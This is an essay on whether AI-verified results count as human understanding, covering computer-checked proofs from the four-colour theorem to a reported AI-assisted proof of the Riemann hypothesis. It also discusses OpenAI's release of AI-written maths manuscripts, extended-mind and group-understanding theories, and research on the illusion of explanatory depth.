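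A pupil can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, check her arithmetic, and be certain that the total is 5,050. Or she can pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Both methods prove the answer, but pairing the numbers also lets her see why it is right and work out the total for the numbers up to 1,000 in her head.

### The four-colour theorem

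In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. They supposed that some maps need five colours and showed that the smallest of these must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show, for each arrangement, that any map that contains it and needs five colours can be shrunk to a smaller map that also needs five. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours.

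The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check it. Nobody could do this with the computer's part of the four-color proof. Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem, but he thought people who accepted it were relying on something like a laboratory experiment and had changed what they meant by a proof. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, who begins announcing results that he says he has checked himself but whose arguments are too long to print. His colleagues trust him enough to accept these results under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko denied that this would still be mathematics. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, though people have better grounds for relying on computers.

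William Thurston, a Fields Medalist, saw the controversy differently. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that people had little doubt that the theorem was true or the proof correct, but they also wanted to understand why it was true. He thought a mathematician's job was to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that theorems and proofs were valuable because they helped with that.

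Mathematicians did come to accept the proof. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) say this was partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program that checked the cases. Later work strengthened the evidence. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and colleagues cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a program could check every step, including the code that goes through the cases. But even the shorter list is more than a person can take in. Someone who knows the strategy can explain why it is enough to deal with the arrangements on the list, but can't explain why every one of them can be shrunk, beyond saying that the computer found a way each time.

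### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Gonthier used a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Lean is a well-known example. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small section of Lean's code called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

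If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. But the statement may not mean what people think it means. For example, Lean's main library, Mathlib, treats any number divided by zero as zero, so a carelessly written statement about fractions could be true in Lean for a reason its author didn't intend. A person has to compare the statement with the original question, though this is usually far less work than checking the proof. The kernel's acceptance of a proof also doesn't explain why the statement is true.

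Checking and understanding can still help each other. In 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked people who worked on formal proofs to check an argument of his. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it, and after half a year the checkers found that it was correct. Scholze already understood most of the argument, and he said the checking showed him what made it work.

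Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, was certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true before he understood why. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, which would mean that the number of primes up to any given size stays close to mathematicians' estimates. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, and published it as some 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it full-time at ten seconds a line would take more than 23 years.

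The next day, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They also confirmed that the formal statement matches Riemann's and that the proof adds no assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

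Alpöge said that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and Techno-Science reports that he does not yet understand all of it. He had steered the search, so there was some human strategy behind the proof, but near the end Claude had far outpaced him. Hadari and Koberda (2026) argue in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that certifying the proof allowed mathematicians to publicly justify accepting the theorem. Explaining why the argument works, and which of its ideas matter, was further work. The mathematicians were like the hydrologist with several hundred pages of equations, but they had far better grounds for believing that the pages were right.

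They can use the theorem in the meantime. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could prove that it never errs only by assuming a generalized version of the Riemann hypothesis. The certified proof covers that version, so people now know that the test never errs, and they can explain how it works up to the point where it relies on the hypothesis.

### The 722 manuscripts

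Alpöge released one theorem and its corollaries with a complete formal proof. Six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many without a formal proof. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families of related results, and OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of these families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and that results took an average of about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

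About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the rest might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three because of a single wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant and found that just one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

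AI systems can also read a manuscript and look for mistakes, but this gives much weaker assurance than a formal proof, because a system that reports no mistakes may have missed some. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an automated referee, OSVerify, that found a substantial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's own reviewers had missed all of them, though the main conclusions still held after correction. In another case, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed a repaired proof three times and found nothing wrong, and OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it.

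Mathematicians disagreed about how readable the manuscripts were. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought those he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who could make no sense of the paper solving one of his favourite problems and said he would have put it in the bin as a journal editor. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics.

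Others objected to OpenAI's approach. The company had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which wanted laboratories to pay for the work of understanding such results. The group also asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. In the blog post *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University complained that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, which is only a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI had exploited this system.

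As a young man, Thurston quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field, saying he was solving all its problems. He thought plenty of good questions remained, and that his papers had given people results without the way of thinking behind them. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to teach others how he thought. OpenAI's release has had an effect like that of his early papers. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said the release had wiped out the research programmes of many young mathematicians.

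Some evidence also suggests that AI systems construct proofs differently from people. Mathematicians often state an intermediate claim because they will use it several times, which shortens the proof. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured the Lean proofs in 96 of OpenAI's projects with and without their intermediate claims. He found that 40% of the proofs were larger with the claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Readers who look to the intermediate claims for the ideas of a proof will find many that don't shorten it. But Aryal did not test whether anyone could follow the proofs. He also found that OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they call more automated procedures.

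*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports a related result for proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Judged by which earlier results they cited, proofs from separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs. People may still be able to understand AI proofs, though they may first have to reorganize them. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) went through 38 of OpenAI's families to extract reusable ideas, without certifying the proofs. People can start trying to understand a proof before it is verified, because they can learn a useful method even from an argument that turns out to have a gap.

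### Heidari and Mohseni's two kinds of finding

Heidari, a computer scientist, and Mohseni, a philosopher, begin with an imagined oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. It is the bare answer about the dam, extended to all of science. They think that people should use its answers, but that something would be missing from a world that relied on it. Nobody could explain why a vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle were withdrawn. They assume that AI is more accurate than human researchers at the core tasks of science, so their case does not depend on its making mistakes. On their view, one indispensable aim of science is human understanding that a community shares and passes on. They distinguish three dimensions of it:

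- Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limitations.
- Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and, if necessary, reject it.
- Capability retention is the community's ability to keep doing the work without depending entirely on a particular AI system.

A finding is verified when people have checked it by methods their field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It is understood when people in the field can also explain, defend and contest it. The day after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians could explain what his theorem claimed and assumed, but not how the whole proof worked. They could run any checker on the code, but they couldn't contest ideas they had not yet found in it. If Claude and the code had both vanished, probably no one could have reproduced the proof.

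Heidari and Mohseni expect AI to verify results faster than people can understand them, and propose four rules for managing the gap:

1. A paper that reports an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands should say so.
3. Funders should pay for the work of turning verified findings into understood ones, and institutions should give credit for it.
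4. This work should start with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people should value or pursue.

Under the second rule, a paper that uses Miller's test and relies on the new proof would mention that nobody can yet fully explain the proof. Under the fourth, Riemann's hypothesis would come near the front of the queue, because many other results rely on it. Many of the 722 manuscripts could wait indefinitely.

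The pair discuss two objections that bear directly on such findings. Ortmann argues that depending on a reliable AI poses no new problem. They reply that when someone relies on a human expert, the understanding still exists in a person whom others can question. Reliability may be enough for knowledge, they say, but science also aims at understanding. This reply assumes that AI systems are not members of the community that understands, which is a separate dispute. The second objection is that science loses understanding all the time, since few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. They answer that such knowledge usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers, whereas an AI system can take over a task and leave no human with the understanding it displaces. They are right about the difference, but how often AI will displace understanding in this way is an empirical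 question.

A harder problem for the rules is that understanding comes in degrees, but the label is yes-or-no. A specialist can explain the strategy for proving the four-colour theorem but not the outcome of each case, and Alpöge can explain part of his proof. A useful label would have to list the parts people understand. An advantage of the label is that others can test it. A colleague can question an author at a seminar about a result she claims to understand, but nobody can check whether she thought about it before consulting an AI. Heidari and Mohseni disclose that Claude worked from Mohseni's outline to draft the section that sets out the two kinds of finding. By their own test this is acceptable if they can defend the section without Claude's help.

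Someone who thinks science progresses by accumulating knowledge could reject Heidari and Mohseni's whole scheme, because on that view every correct result is progress, whether or not anyone can explain it. Heidari and Mohseni count a correct result as only potential progress until people understand it. But they allow people to use verified findings at once, so in practice the two sides disagree mainly about how much effort to spend on explaining results that already work.

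### Truths too large for a person

Paying people to explain a finding will work only if the finding has an explanation that a person can understand. Logic gives some reason to think that some truths have no such explanation. If we could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a computer could decide whether a statement was provable by trying every string of symbols up to that limit. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide this for every statement. So for any limit we can calculate, some theorem's shortest proof will exceed it.

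The argument doesn't identify any particular theorem, and the ones it guarantees may not interest anybody. The shortest proof is also not always the best measure of an explanation, because a new axiom or concept can make a very long proof short. The length of Alpöge's code shows only that somebody has found a long proof, and a much shorter one may exist.

Computer-generated databases contain the result of every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, and in some of these positions one side can force a win that takes more than 500 moves. A player can check each move against a database, but even grandmasters cannot explain the purpose of most of the moves. There may be no reason for them except that every alternative is worse.

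Hadari and Koberda distinguish concepts that are logically possible from concepts that a given community could develop, and suggest that some may be beyond a community's capacities however long it works. If so, a truth could have a good explanation that relies on concepts no human community would ever develop. They give no example of such a truth.

A group can understand some proofs that are too large for any one person. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, takes up more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. Specialists understand different parts of it and can question each other about them. Mathematicians have worried that this understanding will be lost when the people who worked on the proof retire. Heidari and Mohseni's requirement to pass understanding on is meant to prevent this kind of loss.

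Ted Chiang's short story *Catching crumbs from the table*, which *Nature* published in 2000, is about what human scientists might do if most explanations were out of reach. It takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal, 25 years after the last human submitted original research. Gene therapy before birth has produced metahumans, who are far more intelligent than ordinary people and share their findings in a form that ordinary brains cannot receive. Human scientists now work as interpreters, deciphering rough translations of metahuman papers, taking apart metahuman devices, and scanning metahuman laboratories from a distance. The narrator defends this work against critics who compare it to studying how to smelt bronze when steel tools are on sale. The narrator argues that interpreters may notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a treatment that would gradually raise an ordinary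 adult's intelligence to the metahuman level.

Xie's search for reusable ideas and Aryal's measurements are already work of this kind. Aryal takes an encouraging view of it, comparing AI-written proofs to Tycho Brahe's decades of planetary observations, in which Johannes Kepler later found the laws of planetary motion. Interpreting someone else's results can be great science. But Kepler was the first to find his laws, whereas the metahumans in Chiang's story already have the explanations that the human scientists are looking for.

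On Thurston's view, interpreters would keep the most important part of mathematics, which is increasing human understanding. But they would lose much of what Hadari and Koberda call figuring out, which is finding the concepts and questions that make an inquiry possible. Their example is a 17-page letter in which Robert Langlands set out ideas that have occupied mathematicians ever since. An interpreter might still have such ideas, but she would have less reason to expect to be the first.

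Interpretation also requires expertise, which mathematicians have mostly gained by doing research. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thinks human expertise in mathematics could disappear altogether. The people now trying to turn Alpöge's code into explanations learned number theory when there were still open problems to work on. If AI systems solve the problems students would have trained on, someone will have to teach those students to do research whose results are already known.

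## Whether a person and an AI can understand together

The mathematicians who are turning Alpöge's code into explanations want to understand the proof themselves. Some philosophers would say that this understanding need not be entirely in their heads. People think with pencils, diagrams and computers. If understanding can lie partly in such things, a person and an AI system might together understand something that the person does not understand alone.

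### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook he takes everywhere, so he looks up the address there and sets off too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If they are right, the writing in the notebook is part of Otto's belief.

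They do not think that a person believes everything she could look up. Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets three conditions:

- it is available, since he always has it with him and can easily find what he needs;
- he relies on it regularly;
- he readily endorses what he reads there, without checking it.

They also consider a fourth condition, that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason, but they doubt that belief requires this. The example rests on the idea that if we would call a process thinking when it goes on in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it goes on outside.

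### Toon's engineer

Believing something is not the same as understanding it, so extended understanding needs its own argument. Adam Toon's *Where is the understanding?* (2015) gives one, using the example of Barbara, an aeronautical engineer. A friend asks her why planes go into a Dutch roll, in which the nose swings from side to side while the wings rock. The equations fill a page of graduate lecture notes. Barbara remembers the principles and the relevant facts about the plane, but she can't connect them in her head. So she writes down some simplified equations, sketches a tilted plane, adds arrows to show how it will move, and sketches its position a moment later. As she draws, she sees how a crosswind turns the nose to the left, which gives the right wing more lift and makes the plane roll left.

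Toon thinks nobody would hesitate to say that Barbara understands Dutch roll. But on most accounts, understanding goes beyond knowledge by including a grasp of how the facts fit together, and Barbara does part of this on paper. Toon compares her to someone who multiplies 567 by 843 by hand. The page turns a task that most people can't do in their heads into a series of easy ones, such as 3 times 7. He concludes that Barbara's understanding spans her brain, her body and the paper. He grants that she is imaginary, and that only research could show whether scientists work this way.

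One objection is that Barbara doesn't really understand Dutch roll if she needs a pen. Toon replies that a person who needs paper for long multiplication can still do arithmetic, though not mental arithmetic. If understanding had to happen entirely in the head, scientists would understand much less than we think. Barbara also isn't following a procedure by rote, because if Tom asks what would happen with swept-back wings, she can make a new sketch and work it out.

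Other critics accept that she understands, but locate the understanding in her head. They suggest that she may draw only to explain something to Tom, or to rediscover an explanation she has forgotten. Toon answers that drawing changes the reasoning she has to do, as writing does in multiplication. He adds that people also have to think for a moment before they explain something simple, and we don't conclude that they had lost their understanding. A subtler critic says that Barbara always had a disposition to understand, and that the paper, like the oxygen in the room, is a condition for exercising it. On this view, she can throw the paper away once she has seen the answer. Toon asks why we should assume that the sketches ever get copied into her head. This is a fair question, though some people may need to draw a sketch only once for it to stay in their heads. The feeling of sudden insight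 is certainly Barbara's alone, but Toon, like Hazlett, doesn't count it as part of understanding.

The philosopher Robert Rupert accepts that thinking depends heavily on tools but denies that the tools are part of it. Toon prefers the stronger view that they are, but doesn't claim to have proved it. In *Theoretical virtues of cognitive extension*, Hvorecký and Miłkowski discuss the suspicion that such views describe the same causes under different labels. They think the choice still matters, partly because once we count tools as part of the mind, it is hard to say where to stop. The hydrologist doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view she needs to know what a person must be able to do with a tool to understand something through it.

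Toon addresses the problem of where to stop with his own example. Tom is at his computer and has the web address of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) course on aircraft. The course contains all the information he needs, and he might master it in time, but he doesn't yet understand Dutch roll. Toon explains this with Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Tom can't easily access the information or automatically endorse it, and he would answer slowly and hesitantly. This explanation worked better in 2015 than it does now, because today Tom could ask a chatbot, accept its reply and read it aloud within seconds, yet understand no more than the boy who repeats "faulty wiring".

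### From reliance to use

Suppose the hydrologist has used her system for years. She carries it on her phone, consults it about every dam and accepts its answers. It meets the first three conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does, but not the fourth, since she never accepted an answer before the system produced it. But the conditions were meant to settle what a person believes, so at most they show that she already believed, before she asked, that the section would fail, not that she understood why. Otto's notebook likewise gives him no idea why the museum is on 53rd Street. Toon himself says that extended understanding must meet stricter conditions than extended belief. Another problem is that a hydrologist who checks whether the system's record covers old earth dams, as she should, meets the endorsement condition less well than one who accepts every answer.

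The system's opacity does not prevent joint understanding. Brie Gertler, a critic of Clark and Chalmers, summarizes their view that a calculator could be part of a person's thinking if she kept it clipped to her and used it consistently. Few people know how a calculator finds a square root, and nobody can follow the workings of her own neurons. The strongest argument for joint understanding is that the hydrologist can understand with her brain without being able to follow its workings, so it is unclear why she must be able to follow the system's.

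Clark and Chalmers's idea about location suggests an answer. If the same network were inside her skull, she would now and then feel a strong conviction, right 97% of the time, that some section of a dam will fail. She would forecast well, but she still couldn't tell the mayor why the section will fail. If the network wouldn't give her understanding from inside her head, it doesn't do so from her phone. By relying on it, she may make its accuracy her own, as a person with a calculator is good at square roots, but she doesn't come to understand the dam.

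By turning one part of a ball-and-stick model about a bond, a chemist can find that two groups of atoms collide, so the molecule can't easily take that shape. *External representations and scientific understanding* (Kuorikoski and Ylikoski 2015) treats modelling as extended cognition to explain how manipulating a model can give people new understanding of the world. Stegmann agrees that moving physical parts can take the place of explicit reasoning, but argues that the model need not literally be part of the thinking. The chemist doesn't need to know how the factory made the plastic, because she can answer a new question by moving the model and see what in the structure produces the answer.

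People often understand the world through a theory, model or map. Malfatti (2022) argues in *Understanding phenomena* that this requires understanding the theory, model or map itself. On a map where a millimetre stands for ten miles, Rome and Miami might be 50 centimetres apart, representing 5,000 miles. Someone who can read the map can also work out the distance from Rome to Cairo, but someone who knows only the 5,000-mile figure can't. Similarly, someone who has only the bare answer about the dam can't use it to work out answers to related questions.

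The table sets this requirement beside the three conditions. Only Barbara and the chemist meet it.

| User and tool | Available? | Relied on? | Readily endorsed? | Can the user work out a new case with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and his notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it holds only what he wrote down |
| Barbara with pen and paper | Almost anywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom with the web address | Slowly | No | Probably not | Not until he has worked through the course |
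| A chemist with a molecular model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hydrologist with bare answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, she has to ask again |

The hydrologist could get closer to understanding by asking about the same section at twenty different reservoir heights, then with clay in place of sand, and looking for a pattern in the answers. She would be using the system as an experimental apparatus, and the pattern might lead her to suspect seepage. But she would have to know what to vary, and she would have to reason from the pattern to the cause herself.

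### The driver and the safety system

Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, describe a driver named Bob who is bad at identifying or explaining safe driving. He obeys the prompts of his car's safety system, and his driving record is excellent. The system may contain many rules for safe driving, but it can't drive without him. Does Bob understand safe driving?

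On their theory, anyone who judges whether a subject understands something has in mind some set of relevant inputs, such as questions or situations. The subject's responses to those inputs fully describe its understanding, in that judge's view. The subject can be a person, a machine, or a person with a notebook, so one could treat Bob and the safety system as a single subject that responds very well. Zhang and colleagues think this hides a useful fact, that Bob's understanding is relative to a particular aid. They point out that people often understand things relative to an aid, and that it matters whether someone handles a multiplication table from memory, with an algorithm or from notes. They count learning as turning inputs into aids within oneself, so if Bob came to brake before the prompt, he would have learned something.

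This way of talking is sensible because it makes people say which aid they mean. But the theory doesn't say how good the responses must be, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the verdict depends heavily on which inputs the judge includes. If she includes only wet roads and busy junctions, Bob with his system may do as well as an expert. If she also asks why he should slow down at a certain bend, Bob and a system that only issues prompts will fail. Likewise, the hydrologist and a system that gives bare answers can together say which sections will fail, but not why.

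If the system can also explain itself, the hydrologist can read its explanation aloud. A mayor who can't tell whether the hydrologist follows the explanation or is only reciting it might wrongly conclude that the pair understands the dam. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which a person who can't tell English from French watches an AI model handle French and credits it with understanding English.

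### Groups that understand

People also say that a laboratory or a committee understands something. Hardwig allowed that a community might know what no member knows, but understanding is harder to attribute to a group because somebody has to do the grasping. Boyd's *Group Understanding* gives a counterexample to the simplest view, that a group understands something if all or most of its members do. In a pair of historians, Celine thinks barbarian invasions brought down Rome, and Tamika blames corruption. Suppose either cause would have been enough, so each historian has part of the truth. Each understands the fall of Rome to some degree, but because they reject each other's explanations, the two together can't offer one.

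Boyd therefore prefers the view that a group's understanding doesn't depend only on what its members understand. He compares a group grasping something that no member does to four friends hauling a man out of a fast river on a rope that none of them could hold alone. A group grasps why something is so if its members between them have the fact and the reasons for it, and if they rely on one another, each recognizing that they share a goal and can't reach it alone. Boyd contrasts two garages with equally skilled mechanics. In one, the specialists in brakes, wheels and engines trust each other and share what they find, so they can discover that a noise comes from the brakes and the alignment together, and explain this to the owner. In the other, the mechanics distrust each other, and although they also get the car repaired, they can't say what was wrong with it.

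Heidari and Mohseni, whose account of science relies on collective understanding, credit Boyd with the warning that a group's understanding is empty if no member needs to grasp anything. Boyd's good garage avoids this risk because each mechanic grasps part of the problem. In Malfatti's more extreme case, all the science teachers at a school are like Lilith. They privately reject the accepted theory of climate change, but as a group they commit to it when they prepare to answer students' questions. Malfatti argues that the group understands the rise in temperatures although no teacher does. Each teacher still understands the theory, however.

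Others doubt that groups literally understand anything. Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, argue that saying a scientific community understands something is a loose way of saying that at least one member understands it, partly thanks to the community, and has shared this understanding by the community's accepted methods. They therefore accept that astronomers understood planetary orbits in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory, though few of his colleagues accepted it. Kirk Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, argues that when a group solves a problem, we need to suppose only that several people solved it, not that the group is a further agent. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) avoids the issue by defining collective understanding as a capacity. A group has it when its members have complementary understanding, can find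 and combine the expertise they need, can examine disagreements, and can keep this up as people come and go.

All these views require the members to grasp something, but they differ over how much and what to call the result. The hydrologist who has only the answer brings some understanding of water to her partnership with the system, but none of soil. If either of them grasps how the soil will behave, it must be the system.

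### AI systems as members

In a favourable case, the two might resemble Boyd's good garage. She forecasts the flood, the system works out what the water will do to the embankment, and neither could manage alone. But Boyd requires members to recognize that they depend on each other, and it is doubtful that a current AI system does so in the relevant sense. He also requires the reasons for the fact to be present somewhere in the group. If the system based its warning on the dam's age and repairs, neither of them has the reason why the section will fail, so they do not understand it together.

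Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *The "artificial mathematician" objection*, ask whether computers could be fellow inquirers with mathematicians instead of only a method. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) defends a similar hope for science and policy against the worry that opaque systems can't give reasons. Human scientists can't reliably report how they reached their ideas either, and science gets by because others demand evidence and arguments before they accept a claim. A well-structured group of AI models with different designs and training could do the same, with one model pointing out an uncertainty or assumption that another had missed. This is a good answer to the claim that opacity alone disqualifies AI systems from scientific debate. It helps the hydrologist less, because she would learn why the section will fail from a debate between models only if she could follow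 it.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that even if AI systems were members of the scientific community, their understanding would not count as the human understanding that science aims at. Part of this is true by definition, but they also give reasons. A society can contest and correct only what its people understand, so if AI systems understood the world and no human did, people could control nature but could not govern how that control was used. And a community can't share understanding or pass it on if that understanding stays in a system that can't convey it to people.

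Heidari and Mohseni are more open about membership itself. Communities decide who belongs and who can answer for a claim, and they have changed both decisions before. At present nobody can sanction an AI system the way a scientific community sanctions its members, and the system has no reputation at stake in what it claims. If future systems took part in the practices by which scientists answer for their claims, Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to deny them standing. This seems right, but it also limits what membership could do for the hydrologist. A human soil scientist is already a full member, and having one as a colleague doesn't make the hydrologist understand soil.

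### Taking the person out

We can find out what a person contributes to a joint understanding by imagining the same work without her. If the hydrologist uses a system that gives answers without explanations, a clerk could paste in the survey data and get the same warning. But without Barbara, the paper stays blank. Bob, the driver, is a harder case. The safety system can't drive, so without him the car stays in the garage. But any other obedient driver would have as good a record, so Bob operates the car and obeys the system but contributes no judgement about what is safe.

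Boyd's account gives the same result. He changes the rescue so that one friend is a bodybuilder who could pull the man out alone, while the others hold the rope to look helpful. The group then has no grasp of the rope, because the others rely on the bodybuilder but he does not rely on them. The same is true of a group project in which one student does all the work. On this account, a hydrologist who contributes only the question is like a friend who only holds the rope.

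A good objection to this test is that a person can understand an answer without having contributed to it. A large team of dam engineers might reach the same conclusion without one of its members, even though she understood it as well as the others. Watson contributes nothing to Holmes's solution, but he understands it. The hydrologist who follows the explanation about the sand understands why the section will fail, though the system would have produced the same explanation for anyone who asked. The objection shows that she understands, but not that the understanding is joint, because she has her own understanding of an explanation that came from the system.

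Defenders of joint understanding have a better reply if they compare what happens after the first answer. Suppose that at another dam the system predicts failure from seepage and explains how the water will carry off the sand, assuming the flood will last several days. The hydrologist follows the explanation, but she also knows the river and expects the water to stay high for only six hours. She asks whether a channel could work its way back under the dam in that time, which a clerk wouldn't have known to ask. The system concludes that the section will probably survive this flood but might not survive a longer one. The final explanation combines her knowledge of the river with the system's account of the soil, and it is hers because she can follow both parts and could challenge either.

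If the system had given only conclusions, she could still have entered the six hours and seen the answer change from "will fail" to "will hold". She would still have had to decide whether to warn the towns, and to answer for the decision. But she would not have known why six hours made a difference.

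## The illusion of understanding, and what people retain after using AI

A hydrologist who watches an answer change from "will fail" to "will hold" may realize that she doesn't know why. Zagzebski thinks understanding always comes with an awareness of it, so she would expect the hydrologist to be able to tell that she doesn't understand. In a 2001 passage that Grimm quotes, Zagzebski says knowledge is different, because whether a belief is true depends on the world outside the believer's mind, so people can know something without knowing that they know it. She adds that someone troubled by sceptical doubts can trust what seems to be understanding more than almost any other state of mind.

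The claim that nobody understands without being aware of it is hard to test, because researchers would have to find people who understand something and sincerely deny it. It is easier to test whether people who feel they understand something really do.

### Zippers, search engines and helium rain

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the way 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. Participants then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their first ratings averaged around the middle of the scale, the psychologist Steven Sloman told Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone*. The ratings were lower after people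 had tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated themselves less about national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later researchers found the illusion in children and in experts.

Some of the drop may come from people misunderstanding the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. A person who rates her understanding of zippers a five may mean that she can do up a coat. In the same way, a hydrologist who has used her system for ten years might sincerely say that she understands dams when she only understands how to get good answers about them.

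The experiment also offers Zagzebski some support. People lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to write an explanation, so they could discover gaps without anyone marking their work. This self-check seems to work, but it takes more effort than a quick look inward. It also finds only missing steps. Grimm's refrigerator owner could write out a complete explanation that starts from the unplugged cord and still be wrong about the short circuit.

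In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) report nine experiments on internet search and conclude that people mistake access to information for personal understanding of it. In the first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge*, about 200 Americans considered four questions, such as how a zipper works. Half looked up the answers online, and the rest used no outside sources. When the researchers then gave everyone new questions, those who had searched online rated their own knowledge more highly.

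Other researchers have replicated the effect. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments in which some people searched for explanations and others read the same explanations without searching. The searchers rated their ability to explain more highly, so the difference can't be due to what they read. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) found that people who used Google to answer general knowledge questions overestimated how much they would know without it. But according to *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation that covers nine experiments, the effect depends on which cues people have while they search.

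People can feel that they understand something merely because somebody else does. Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb invented natural phenomena, such as a weather system with helium rain, and described them briefly without explaining them. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports four experiments with nearly 700 participants in all. In the first, with 69 people, those who heard that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their own understanding at 2.42 out of 7 on average, against 1.79 for the others. In the second, with 106 people, the averages were 1.93 and 1.63. When participants in the second experiment heard that scientists understood the phenomenon but had to keep the explanation secret, the average was 1.77. Fullerton, Sloman and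 Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the basic effect in China too.

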